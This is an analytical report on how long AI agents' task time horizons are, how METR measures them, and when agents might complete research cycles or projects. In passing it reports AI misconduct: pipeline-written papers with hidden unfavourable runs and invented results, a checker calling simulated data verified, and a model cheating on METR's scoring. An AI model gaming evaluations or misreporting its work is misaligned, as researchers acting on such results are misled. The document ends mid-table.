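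The next table shows what happens when the checker in the earlier example lets some faulty work through. The agent still succeeds on 60% of tries, the tries are independent, and the checker still accepts all correct work.

| Faulty work the checker accepts | Cycle is right | Cycle finishes with an undetected error | Cycle stops after three rejected tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 0% | 28% |
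| A fifth | 45% | 39% | 15% |
| Half | 23% | 73% | 4% |

With a checker that misses half of all errors, the agent finishes 96% of its cycles, but fewer than a quarter of those are right. With a perfect checker it finishes only 72%, so the number of finished cycles alone would make the worse checker look better.

Some evidence on checking comes from *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a study of 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. Most of the tasks were web research questions, and the rest were programming. The first error that led to the failure typically came 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the agents' own record contained evidence of the error before the run failed, sometimes from the moment they made it, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. In one run, a checking agent noted that some distances to gyms were "simulated"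 and still reported the gyms as verified.

An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response fully removed the error. Usually the agents changed their next action and kept the false belief behind the error. Restarting from just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so a restart would have repeated it.

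These figures make checking look worse than it is, because Wang and colleagues included only failed runs, leaving out those in which a check worked and the task succeeded. An AI model also annotated the runs, no human checked a sample of its annotations, and the systems were older than today's best agents. Still, the early errors and faulty plans suggest that retries have limits, because repeating the build step doesn't fix an error in an experiment's design. The researchers judged that an independent reviewer reading the ignored evidence could have caught the error in 74% of the runs, but they did not test this by rerunning the agents with a reviewer.

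### FARS, a pipeline with planned stages

*FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline of AI agents that already splits studies up in this way, turning broad research topics into short papers without human help. Each paper states and tests one hypothesis, so it covers roughly one research cycle plus choosing the question and writing the paper.

FARS works in four stages: ideation, planning, experiment and writing. Its developers included the planning stage because they found that agents given a whole study tend to rush through it in one pass and declare it finished after a shallow attempt. A planning agent breaks each proposal into items, and each item into ordered steps with specific instructions. The items fall into five categories, which are carried out in order: setting up the software, running the baseline experiments, running the main experiments, evaluating whether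 the evidence supports the hypothesis and, only if it does, doing further analysis.

The system checks the work between these steps. A program checks that the plan has the right format and order. Before each item, a separate review agent compares the proposed work with the original proposal and sends the work back until it can approve it. Afterwards the agent assesses its own results, and a program confirms that the expected output exists. That last check can detect a missing file but not a misleading comparison. At the ideation stage, if a proposal keeps failing its automated review, the system reaches a retry limit and goes ahead with the best draft it has.

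In its first public run the system produced 166 papers in 417 hours, at about $1,120 each. Volunteers recruited by the developers wrote 282 reviews of 140 of the papers, and could inspect the code, logs and raw results. The average rating was 3.17 on a scale from 0 to 10, where 6 is the threshold for acceptance. Only 2 of the 95 papers with more than one review averaged 6.

Almost every review (93%) criticised the experiments, most often for covering too few datasets or settings. That partly reflects the short format, but Tang and colleagues say some papers failed to support even their one central claim. Someone reading only the paper would miss the most serious problems. Forty-four per cent of reviews described at least one integrity problem, such as an unfair comparison, hidden unfavourable runs or invented results. Thirteen per cent found inconsistent results or numbers, even though the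 writing stage checks figures against the saved data.

The developers also had an AI reviewer score the papers. It gave an average of 5.00, while the human average per paper was 3.23, so it would be a generous checker if a pipeline used it to decide which work to accept. It hardly ever gave a 6, so a strict enough threshold could have rejected most of the papers, but it would also have rejected good ones.

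FARS shows that a pipeline can repeatedly take agents from a hypothesis to a written result, even with early-2026 models. It gives much less support to the idea that splitting the cycle lowers the required time horizon, because finishing a study often didn't mean getting it right. The developers don't report how the same agents perform without the pipeline, which would show how much the stages and checks add.

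### Why the required horizon could be longer than the cycle

A lab's experiments often lack the clear goals and automatic scores of METR's tasks. When Kwa and colleagues read a sample of failed runs for their 2025 study, they noticed that agents still struggled when feedback was unclear or when they had to seek out information they needed. Those agents are old, but the analysis phase of a research cycle seems to present very similar difficulties.

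Nobody has measured how much this would shorten an agent's horizon, but a comparison in the other direction suggests it could be a lot. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) estimates that the 50% horizon on software tasks with easily verified results is around 20 times as long as on METR's suite, and that a gap of well over 100 times is plausible. The author had expected a gap of about 4 times. If this one researcher's estimate is right, two tasks of the same length can require very different horizons. Cycles that end in a number anyone can check may be much easier for agents than METR's scale implies, and cycles that end in an interpretation could be much harder.

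Reliability is the other reason. METR reports the 50% horizon mainly because it is the easiest to estimate, and labs would not choose a 50% success rate for their experiments. That rate is still useful if the agent reports when it couldn't finish, because the lab can try again or give the work to a person. It may be useless if failures look like successes. For example, if an agent's answers to yes-or-no questions are right half the time, with no sign of which are wrong, they are no more informative than coin tosses.

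Errors also build up when one result feeds into the next. Clark gives the example of AI systems that train their own successors, where a safety technique that works 99.9% of the time would work about 95% of the time after 50 generations and about 60% after 500. Similarly, if a research project has 20 cycles, each with a 95% chance of being right, and nobody catches the errors, all 20 will be right only 36% of the time.

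### What forecasters have chosen

The best-known published requirement is far longer than any research cycle. It comes from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts when AI will reach the "automated coder" milestone, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group's model includes the 80% horizon an AI would need to reach that point. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its two lead forecasters, cut his median for this requirement in April 2026 from three years (about 6,000 expert-hours) to one (about 2,000). He based the change on how impressive he found Claude Opus 4.6, not on a new measurement of how long engineering tasks are.

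His colleague Eli Lifland's median is 125 years, or 250,000 expert-hours. Replying to an AI Futures Project follower, Lifland gave several reasons for the difference. Kokotajlo thinks the automated coder can be less reliable than Lifland thinks it must be, and that the tasks it has to take over are shorter. They disagree about task length partly because they differ on how to count work that many people do in parallel. If ten engineers spend a year building one system, a forecaster could call it a one-year task or a ten-year task. Kokotajlo also argues that the AI only needs to handle tasks long enough for its horizon to start growing faster than the work it still has to do. Lifland wrote that he didn't fully understand this argument.

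The 125-fold gap between them moves the forecast date by only about 14 months in the project's model, but it shows how little evidence there is for any particular requirement. The forecasters seem to agree, because in an August 2026 update the AI Futures Project gave most weight to a different measure, how much AI speeds up coding, partly because it is clearer how large a speedup would correspond to an automated coder.

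A research cycle requires a much shorter time horizon than automated coding does. An automated coder has to replace a company's whole engineering staff, including on projects that take years, while a cycle is one experiment of 8 to 40 hours. Kokotajlo's requirement of one working year for an automated coder is 100 times the middle estimate of 20 hours for a cycle. Applying that requirement to a research cycle would give a date that is far too late, and the date when agents can complete a cycle would be far too early as a forecast for automated coding.

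### A required horizon for one cycle

By the arithmetic above, an agent needs a 50% horizon of about 4 to 12 hours to complete a 20-hour cycle if a pipeline splits the cycle into five steps and checks them almost perfectly. If the agent does the cycle in one piece and half the attempts may fail, it needs 20 hours. If those one-piece attempts must succeed 80% of the time, it needs about 60 to 210 hours, depending on the curve, or about 80 to 120 using the gaps between 50% and 80% horizons that Kwa and colleagues found in earlier models.

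Which value fits depends mainly on how easily someone can check the result. The lowest is reasonable for work like speeding up a training program, where a timer and a set of correctness tests come close to a perfect checker. For most cycles, 20 hours is a better minimum, because agents often fail the same step repeatedly and the checks available for experimental design and interpretation miss many errors. If a lab wants to act on the results without a researcher reviewing them, the 80% figure is more suitable, but even that figure doesn't account for work messier than METR's tasks.

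## How long are AI agents' time horizons now, and how well are they known?

METR estimates that the best agents of 2026 complete about half of the software tasks that would take a person somewhere between 12 hours and a working week. That range lies within the 4 to 210 hours of time horizon that a 20-hour research cycle might require, so a measurement error of a factor of two or three could change the conclusion about whether agents can already complete a cycle. Errors of that size are common at the top of METR's scale, because its test suite has few tasks that the best agents still fail.

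### From GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

The table lists 50% horizons for some of the models that held the record when METR measured them. The first five rows come from METR's January 2026 release of Time Horizon 1.1. Lee gives the figures for Claude Opus 4.6, and METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026. The last column shows the upper end of each interval divided by the lower end.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Upper ÷ lower |
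|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 min | 1.6–6.9 min | 4.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 h | 32 min – 1 h 46 min | 3.3 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min – 3 h 21 min | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min – 8 h | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min – 12 h 9 min | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 h | 5–66 h | 13 |
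| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | At least 16 h | 8.5–55 h | 6.5 |

METR calculates the intervals by bootstrapping. It recalculates the horizon many times, each on a random redraw of the task families, tasks and attempts, and reports the range that contains 95% of the results. The interval therefore shows how much the estimated horizon depends on which tasks happen to be in the suite, but it doesn't account for other errors, such as inaccurate human completion times or a curve of the wrong shape.

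Until late 2025, the upper end of the interval was usually three or four times the lower end. For Opus 4.6 it was 13 times, or almost four doublings. The interval for Mythos Preview is narrower, but that doesn't mean its horizon is better known. METR gave the central value only as a minimum, and now warns on its page of current measurements that anything above 16 hours is unreliable with the existing tasks.

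The 80% horizons are much shorter than the 50% horizons and have risen less evenly. On the first task suite, o3 and Claude Opus 4 both had an 80% horizon of 20 minutes and GPT-5 had one of 25 minutes, according to the forum user tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 27 minutes, about a third longer than o3, while its 50% horizon was three times o3's. In August 2025 a commenter in the same thread doubted that any model that year could reach eight times GPT-5's 80% horizon, and none did. The following spring, METR's figure for Mythos Preview was 3 hours 6 minutes, more than seven times GPT-5's, although it was measured on the newer suite. That is less than a sixth of a 20-hour cycle.

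METR's series also has gaps. An evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, and METR says its page isn't a complete record of the most capable models. By August 2026 it had published no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3. The highest point on the chart can therefore lag behind the best available model, even when the measurement is accurate.

### Competing doubling times

Published doubling times differ by more than a factor of two. The last column converts each one into growth over a year.

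| Data | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Models from 2019 to 2025, first suite | 196 days (interval 162–223) | 3.6× |
| Models since 2023, first suite | 165 days (129–211) | 4.6× |
| Models since 2023, Time Horizon 1.1 | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9× |
| Models since 2024, first suite | 109 days | 10× |
| Models since 2024, Time Horizon 1.1 | 89 days | 17× |
| UK AI Security Institute, METR's 80% horizons | 4.2 months | 7.2× |
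| Anthropic | About 4 months | 8× |

The first five rows come from METR's January release. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published its figure in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), and Anthropic published its own in *When AI builds itself*.

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of starting date. The seven-month doubling time averages in the slow growth between GPT-2 and GPT-4, and a forecaster who thinks progress sped up in 2024 has good reason to exclude those years. But a shorter period contains fewer models, so each one has more influence on the result. According to the LessWrong post *metr time horizons now 10x year*, METR suggested in its original report that growth had sped up to one doubling every three to five months, based on six data points. The January data supported that suggestion, but included only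 14 re-measured models, 11 of which had set a record.

The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR moved to the larger suite, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%. Lower early estimates and higher late ones made the trend steeper, which shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days. The two doubling times are based on overlapping but not identical sets of models, and the two suites share many tasks. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, which it calls a natural result of adding tasks without a rigid selection rule.

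METR published all five of its figures before March 2026, when it corrected an error and lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A correction of that size can change a doubling time measured over a short period. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, the horizon rose from 60 to 320 minutes in nine months, doubling roughly every 3.7 months. If the later figure were 20% lower, the doubling time would be about 4.3 months. The correction could therefore explain part of the gap between METR's 89-day doubling time and the later estimates of about four months.

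A reasonable central estimate of the doubling time since 2024 is four months, with a range of three to five. The 89-day figure is the least reliable of METR's estimates because it covers the shortest period and predates the correction. The seven-month figure is better supported for 2019–2025, but every estimate restricted to recent models is shorter.

### Too few tasks that the best agents fail

Only 5 of the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 take a person 16 hours or more. When METR released the suite in January, it was already working on longer tasks because the newest models could do nearly all of the existing ones. A month later, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) called the suite "nearly saturated".

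Adding long tasks helps narrow the uncertainty. On the first suite, the upper end of Opus 4.5's interval was 4.4 times its central estimate. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR itself attributed that upper end, more than 20 hours, to noise. On the new suite, which has about twice as many long tasks, the ratio fell to 2.3. Opus 4.6 came out within weeks, and its ratio was 5.5. Lee quotes David Rein of METR warning that the measurement is "extremely noisy", and Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be a statistical artefact.

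METR's formula shows why the top of the scale is so uncertain. If an agent passes tasks of length $t$ with odds $o$, its 50% horizon is

$$h = t \, o^{1/\beta}$$

When a suite has too few hard tasks, an agent fails too rarely to determine the slope $\beta$, and its estimated horizon is mostly an extrapolation. For example, an agent that passes 75% of 4-hour tasks (odds of 3 to 1) has a horizon of 12 hours if $\beta$ is 1, 16 hours if it is 0.8, and 27 hours if it is 0.58, the slope implied by Opus 4.5's two horizons.

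The March correction concerned this part of the calculation. METR had made a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that discourages extreme values when fitting a curve. Penalising the slope flattens the curve, which moves the 50% point further out for an agent that passes most of the suite. That is presumably why the mistake mattered most for recent models. A 20% change is small beside the intervals in the first table, but it came from a detail of the curve fitting, with the tasks and the agents' results unchanged.

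The lengths of the long tasks are also uncertain. METR had timed people on six tasks of eight hours or more in the first suite and on five in the new one, so all the growth in long tasks came from tasks with estimated times. This may not be a large problem, since the estimates in APEX-Agents were about a quarter too long, which is about a third of a doubling. But those tasks took people less than two hours on average, and there is more to misjudge in a job of several days.

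Witkin objects that METR timed a very small and biased sample of its peers to estimate how long tasks take humans. If those people took twice as long as a typical lab researcher on every task, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be unaffected. A forecast would then be off by one doubling time, or about four months. Timing errors confined to the longest tasks would distort a forecast more, because they would change the slope of the trend at the end from which forecasters extrapolate.

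The software that runs the agents has had a smaller effect. In January METR moved from Vivaria, a system it had built, to Inspect, an open-source one from the UK AI Security Institute. On the first suite's tasks, the move changed GPT-4o's horizon from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes, Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 to 164, and Opus 4.5's from 289 to 270. METR found a statistically significant difference for two of the five models it compared, GPT-4o and o3, both of which did better on Vivaria. On the new suite, three models had nearly the same horizons with either system.

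### How cheating changes the result

A single scoring decision can outweigh all of these errors, as in METR's June 2026 measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's time horizon is 11.3 hours, 71 hours, or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counts the attempts in which the model cheated. METR does not consider these figures robust.

The estimated horizon is lowest if cheating attempts count as failures, highest if they count as successes, and in between if they are left out. A few disputed attempts would make little difference in a suite with plenty of hard tasks, but here they fall among the small number of tasks that determine the upper limit. The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap of more than four and a half doublings, or about a year and a half of progress if the horizon doubles every four months.

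Counting every cheat as a failure probably understates the model's ability, since an agent that exploits a flaw in the scoring program might have solved the task honestly if the flaw hadn't been there, while counting cheats as successes credits it with work it never did. For research, counting cheats as failures is closer to what a lab could use. An agent that raises its score by exploiting the way the lab measures an experiment has produced a false result, and a researcher may need hours to discover that.

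### Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis

Nguyen and Fithian looked for errors in the conversion between human time and difficulty. They used item-response theory, a set of methods from educational testing that estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question from the same set of answers. In their main model, the chance $p$ that AI system $j$ passes task $i$ follows

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha_j - \beta\,\theta_i, \qquad \theta_i = f(\log_2 T_i) + \text{noise}$$

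where $\alpha_j$ is the system's ability, $\theta_i$ is the task's difficulty, $T_i$ is the time the task takes a person, and $f$ converts time into difficulty. METR's method assumes that $f$ is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian replaced it with a monotone spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces that may flatten out but never falls. The noise term lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and lets tasks in the same family resemble one another. The model also allows for the fact that repeated attempts at a task tend to end the same way.

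To test the curve, they divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results on each group with the model fitted to the other four. They compared the curved model with a variant of METR's method, from a METR research note, in which all AI systems share a single slope. The curved model predicted better on all twelve of their accuracy measures. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

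These systems are on the nearly flat part of the curve, between 2 and 30 minutes, where a small gain in ability produces a large jump in the time horizon. This probably helps explain why GPT-4's estimates moved so much between METR's two suites. If success hardly changes with task length, changing a few tasks can shift the 50% point a long way.

Equal steps up a straight line through METR's points don't represent equal progress. The horizon doubled about 5.9 times from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but about 3.1 of those doublings came below 30 minutes, so more than half of the apparent progress was over the easy part of the scale. A forecaster might worry that this makes the recent doubling times too short, and that growth will slow once models have passed the easy part.

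The later measurements don't show such a slowdown. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at one hour, was already past the flat stretch. Mythos Preview reached 16 hours about 13 months later, which is four doublings, or one every three and a quarter months. The two ends of Mythos Preview's interval give doubling times of a little over two months and a little over four. This comparison can't settle the rate, because it uses only two models and the 16 hours is a minimum. It does suggest that the fast trend isn't merely a product of the 2-to-30-minute region.

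Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend. Their method doesn't use release dates, so the trend in their results isn't built into the model. When they rescaled their ability scores to fit METR's chart, the scores nearly matched METR's horizons, more closely than their recalculated horizons did. METR's line may therefore track growing ability well even where its labels in hours are wrong. But comparing agents with a research cycle requires accurate hours.

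In one of their comparisons, the variant with a shared slope predicted results better than METR's original method, which gives each system its own slope, on all but one of the twelve measures. Much of the variation between models' slopes, including the unusually low 0.58 for Opus 4.5, is therefore probably noise. Mythos Preview's 50% horizon is at least 5.2 times its 80% horizon, close to the ratio of four to six in earlier models. So 80 to 120 hours looks more plausible than 210 as the 50% horizon an agent needs to complete a 20-hour cycle 80% of the time.

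Nobody has data on the conversion curve for tasks beyond about 30 hours, the longest in the suite. If the curve is flat again there, horizons would jump as models crossed the flat part. If it is steep, horizons would stall while ability kept rising. Nguyen and Fithian recommend plotting the estimated difficulty of longer tasks against their human times whenever METR adds them, because a straight-line fit would hide either bend.

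### The horizon in late 2026

The title of METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, includes the phrase *getting harder to measure*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), an early report on the update, relays an account in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The same account puts the doubling time at 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth a year. Newsroom America's report describes the figures for how long people take on the added long tasks as estimates, so the new figure probably shares some of the old weakness.

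A figure of about 40 hours fits the earlier series, since going from 16 hours in April to 40 in September is 1.3 doublings in five months, close to the reported rate. It also agrees with an estimate by Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Ramez Naam, reports that Todd used Anthropic's internal capability index to infer that the best available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. But such conversions rely on how scores on general capability indexes have tracked METR's horizons in the past, so they aren't an independent check on METR's scale.

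Naam thinks these figures greatly overstate what agents do in practice, and compares them with data from inside the labs. For example, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed only 46% of research tasks of two to four hours unaided in October.

The most reliable published measurement of a single model is still Mythos Preview's. In spring 2026, an early version had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours on tasks like METR's, with an uncertainty interval starting at 8.5 hours. The best models have improved since, and the horizon of one working week reported in November is the best available guess for the frontier. If its uncertainty is proportionally as wide as Mythos Preview's, the true value could be anywhere from about 16 to 100 hours. An agent with a 16-hour horizon would complete a 20-hour cycle in one piece slightly less than half the time, and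 one with a 100-hour horizon would do so about 80% of the time.

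## When would the trend reach the length of a cycle?

On METR's scale, the best agents probably passed the length of a 20-hour research cycle in spring 2026, if a 50% success rate is enough. At an 80% success rate, steady growth would get them there between late November 2026 and October 2027. Agents would reach the length of a 500-hour project 14 to 32 months after that of a single cycle. These dates depend on the present horizon, the required horizon and the doubling time. All three are uncertain, and which one matters most depends on how long the work is.

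### From a horizon to a date

If the best agents have a horizon of $H_0$ on date $d_0$, and the horizon keeps doubling every $D$ days, it reaches a required horizon $R$ on the date

$$d = d_0 + D\,\log_2\frac{R}{H_0}$$

Going from 16 to 40 hours is a 2.5-fold increase, or log₂(2.5) ≈ 1.32 doublings. At 131 days per doubling, that takes 173 days, so a horizon of 16 hours on 1 April 2026 would reach 40 hours on 21 September.

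The table below starts from Claude Mythos Preview's horizons of 16 hours at 50% success and 3.1 hours at 80%, and counts from 1 April 2026. It uses the doubling times that METR (2026) published for models since 2024 (89 days) and since 2023 (131 days), and the 207 days that Kwa and colleagues originally estimated for 2019 to 2025. The 131-day figure is closest to the central estimate of four months. The table applies the same doubling times to both success rates because Kwa and colleagues found almost the same doubling time at 80% (204 days) as at 50%.

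| Required horizon | Success rate | 89-day doubling | 131-day doubling | 207-day doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | 50% | April 2026 | May 2026 | June 2026 |
| 20 hours | 80% | November 2026 | March 2027 | October 2027 |
| 40 hours | 50% | July 2026 | September 2026 | December 2026 |
| 40 hours | 80% | February 2027 | July 2027 | May 2028 |
| 167 hours | 50% | January 2027 | June 2027 | March 2028 |
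| 167 hours | 80% | August 2027 | April 2028 | July 2029 |
| 500 hours | 50% | June 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 |
| 500 hours | 80% | January 2028 | November 2028 | May 2030 |
| 2,000 hours | 50% | December 2027 | September 2028 | March 2030 |
| 2,000 hours | 80% | July 2028 | August 2029 | July 2031 |

At a 50% success rate, the trend has already passed 40 hours under the two faster doubling times, and reaches it at the end of December 2026 under the slowest. The Time Horizon 1.1 suite can't confirm that agents have passed 40 hours, because METR considers any horizon above 16 hours on it unreliable. The horizon of about one working week reported from the November update fits the table, but only weakly confirms it, because the lengths of the update's longest tasks are also estimates.

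The November figures give similar dates. Faisal's early report on the update put the doubling time at 3.6 months. At that rate, a horizon of 40 hours on 1 September 2026 would reach 167 hours in April 2027, 500 hours in October 2027 and 2,000 hours in May 2028. All three dates fall between those for the 89-day and 131-day doubling times.

Moving from 50% to 80% success takes 2.4 doublings, because Mythos Preview's 50% horizon is about five times its 80% horizon. That would take 7, 10 or 16 months at the three rates. When Ord made the same comparison in 2025, he found that it took two doublings, or 14 months. The gap between the two horizons has not narrowed since then, but the move would take less time at the faster rates.

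The formula treats every doubling of task length as equally hard. Nguyen and Fithian found this roughly true for tasks between 30 minutes and 30 hours, but nobody has checked it for longer ones. The dates for 167 hours and beyond therefore assume that going from a week-long task to a month-long one adds about as much difficulty as going from a day and a quarter to a week.

### How errors move the date

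If a forecaster gets the required horizon wrong by a factor of $f$, the date moves by $D \log_2 f$. A tenfold error is 3.3 doublings, which is about 10 months at an 89-day doubling time, 14 months at 131 days and 23 months at 207 days. An error in the present horizon moves the date equally far in the opposite direction, since the formula depends only on the ratio of the two horizons. Kwa and colleagues used this property to defend their forecast, arguing that even if their measurements were off by a factor of ten, the trend would still lead in under a decade to agents that do many days-long or weeks-long software tasks.

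An error in the doubling time, by contrast, grows with every doubling. Using 207 days instead of 89 adds 118 days each time. At 50%, that delays the 40-hour crossing by 5 months, the 167-hour crossing by 13, the 500-hour crossing by 19 and the 2,000-hour crossing by 27.

The next table compares the horizon errors, using the ranges given earlier. Each date shift is the full distance between the two ends of a range.

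| Input | Range | Spread in doublings | Shift in date (131-day doubling) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of one research cycle | 8–40 hours | 2.3 | 10 months |
| Horizon required for a 20-hour cycle | 4–120 hours | 4.9 | 21 months |
| Mythos Preview's 50% horizon | 8.5–55 hours | 2.7 | 12 months |
| Human completion times | 2.3 times too long or too short | 2.4 | 10 months |

For a single cycle, the projected date depends most on the required horizon. That horizon ranges from what a pipeline with nearly perfect checks needs to what an agent needs if it must complete the cycle in a single attempt with 80% reliability, and the dates for these two cases are almost two years apart. The doubling time barely matters at this length because agents' horizon is already there or close. It matters more for a project. Above a required horizon of about 200 hours, choosing a doubling time of 207 days instead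 of 89 moves the date further than a tenfold error in the required horizon does at the middle rate.

The frontier's current horizon is also very uncertain. At 131 days per doubling, the trend reaches a 50% horizon of 167 hours in June 2027 if Mythos Preview's horizon was 16 hours. The date would be October 2026 if its horizon was 55 hours, and October 2027 if it was 8.5 hours.

The last row of the table comes from *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on LessWrong. ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in METR's human completion times through to the horizons and the doubling time, which widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, which shifts a crossing date by about 3.5, 5 or 8 months at the three rates.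 Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, which would bring every crossing date forward by seven to ten weeks at 131 days per doubling.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of this analysis, far less than it changes with the choice of years to include. Kwa and colleagues expected it to hold steady when the tasks change. They reasoned that tasks that take people the same time vary widely in difficulty for AI, so a suite that happens to be easy or hard for AI shifts every model's results together, moving the trend line up or down without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler couldn't test one possible bias without more data from METR. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the estimated doubling time would be wrong.

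### Three published extrapolations

Kwa and colleagues projected when agents would reach a horizon of one work-month, or 167 hours. They chose that length partly because the researcher Richard Ngo had argued that an AI able to outperform most knowledgeable people on month-long tasks would also be better than people at writing large applications, founding start-ups, making scientific discoveries and similar work. Their other reason was that new employees take roughly a month to settle in and start being useful, so an agent with that horizon might be able to learn a job's context as a new employee does.

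Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date and extended it to 167 hours. To see how much the resulting date depended on their data, they made 10,000 random changes for each of several sources of noise. They resampled the tasks, runs or models, varied the weights and regularisation, or multiplied each task's length by a random factor based on how much people's times varied. The central date was mid-2029, and the 80% interval was about two years wide, starting in mid-2028. The paper gives the end of the interval as mid-2030 in its discussion and mid-2031 in its introduction. The interval does not account for a change in the trend or for differences between benchmark tasks and real work, and Kwa and colleagues attributed most of their uncertainty to these two factors.

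The formula gives an earlier date from the same data. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes in April 2025, which is 6.5 doublings short of 167 hours. At 207 days per doubling, the horizon would reach 167 hours in December 2028, about half a year before METR's central date. The formula starts from o3, which was well above the fitted line, and assumes that this lead will last. METR's date starts from the line itself, which assumes that the frontier will fall back to it.

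So far the frontier has not fallen back to the 207-day trend. A line that doubles every 207 days and reaches 167 hours in mid-2029 passes through about 3 hours in April 2026, when METR measured Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. The larger task suite explains only a little of this gap of more than two doublings, since it raised the estimates for some recent models. Kwa and colleagues also calculated a date from the 2024–2025 trend alone, which put one-month agents as early as the start of 2027. They had little confidence in that date because it was based on only seven models, but it now looks much closer to right than their central date.

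Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) made more recent projections in *The Customer Is the Builder* to estimate when companies might build software with AI agents instead of buying it. They fitted lines to METR's 50% and 80% horizons, once using models since 2023 and once using models since 2019. Following METR's rule, they left out models with a 50% horizon above 16 hours, which excluded Mythos Preview (central estimate 17.4 hours). They extended each line to 8, 40, 167 and 2,000 hours, and repeated the fits on 10,000 random resamples of the models.

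| | Fit since 2023 | Fit since 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hours at 50% | December 2026 | November 2027 |
| 167 hours at 50% | September 2027 | November 2028 |
| 167 hours at 80% | September 2028 | August 2030 |
| 2,000 hours at 80% | January 2030 | August 2032 |

If the trend since 2023 continues, the interval for reaching a 167-hour time horizon at 50% success runs from April 2027 to February 2028. The interval accounts only for the choice of models, not for error from METR's sample of tasks, so the real uncertainty is wider.

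Their doubling time since 2023 is 129 days, almost the same as the 131 used above, but their date for 167 hours is three months later, again because of the fitted line. Counting back from its 40-hour crossing puts the line at roughly 10 hours in April 2026, about two-thirds of a doubling below Mythos Preview. The forecast therefore moves by three months depending on whether the forecaster trusts a single measurement at the unreliable end of METR's scale.

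Malo and colleagues also tested how well this kind of extrapolation had worked by fitting a line only to the frontier models released in 2023 and 2024 and comparing it with eight later ones. All eight were above the line, and the median model had a horizon 3.6 times as long as predicted, almost two doublings ahead. They call their dates an extrapolation, not a forecast, and note that the choice of models and changes in the mix of tasks may have affected the test. Still, this test and the 2025 projection missed in the same direction, and lines that gave heavy weight to older models have so far produced dates that were too late.

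The third extrapolation has had the most prominent backing. It appears in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. By an intelligence explosion they mean AI-driven progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. They write that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI research projects lasting months will be automated by mid-2028. According to a note, this is based on METR's trend, with a doubling time of about three months since 2024. If this continued, AI systems would by mid-2028 complete tasks that take an expert several months.

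Rearranging the formula gives the horizon on a chosen date. The table shows the horizon on 1 July 2028, again starting from Mythos Preview.

| Doubling time | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 9,650 hours (4.8 work-years) | 1,870 hours (11 work-months) |
| 131 days | 1,240 hours (7.4 work-months) | 240 hours (1.4 work-months) |
| 207 days | 250 hours (1.5 work-months) | 49 hours (1.2 work-weeks) |

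At the rate Chan and colleagues use, "several months" is a conservative estimate. The 50% horizon would be nearly five work-years, and even the 80% horizon would be 11 work-months, longer than the one to eight work-months estimated earlier for a typical project. If the horizon doubles every 131 days, their statement holds at a 50% success rate but not at 80%. If it doubles every 207 days, their statement holds at neither.

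Their date is therefore reasonable for benchmark tasks if growth since 2023 continues and a 50% success rate is enough. The claim that projects "will be automated" by then also requires real projects to be about as hard as METR's tasks of the same length. Chan and colleagues themselves say that today's systems sometimes cheat on tasks, misrepresent their work and need human intervention.

### Using the dates as a warning

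A government or lab that wants time to prepare can't wait for the horizon to reach the required length. It has to choose a lower horizon as an alarm. If it wants a lead time $T$ before the horizon reaches $R$, it should set the alarm at

$$A = \frac{R}{2^{\,T/D}}$$

The table shows where the alarm would have to be for one year's notice.

| Horizon to be warned about | 89-day doubling | 131-day doubling | 207-day doubling |
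|---|---|---|---|
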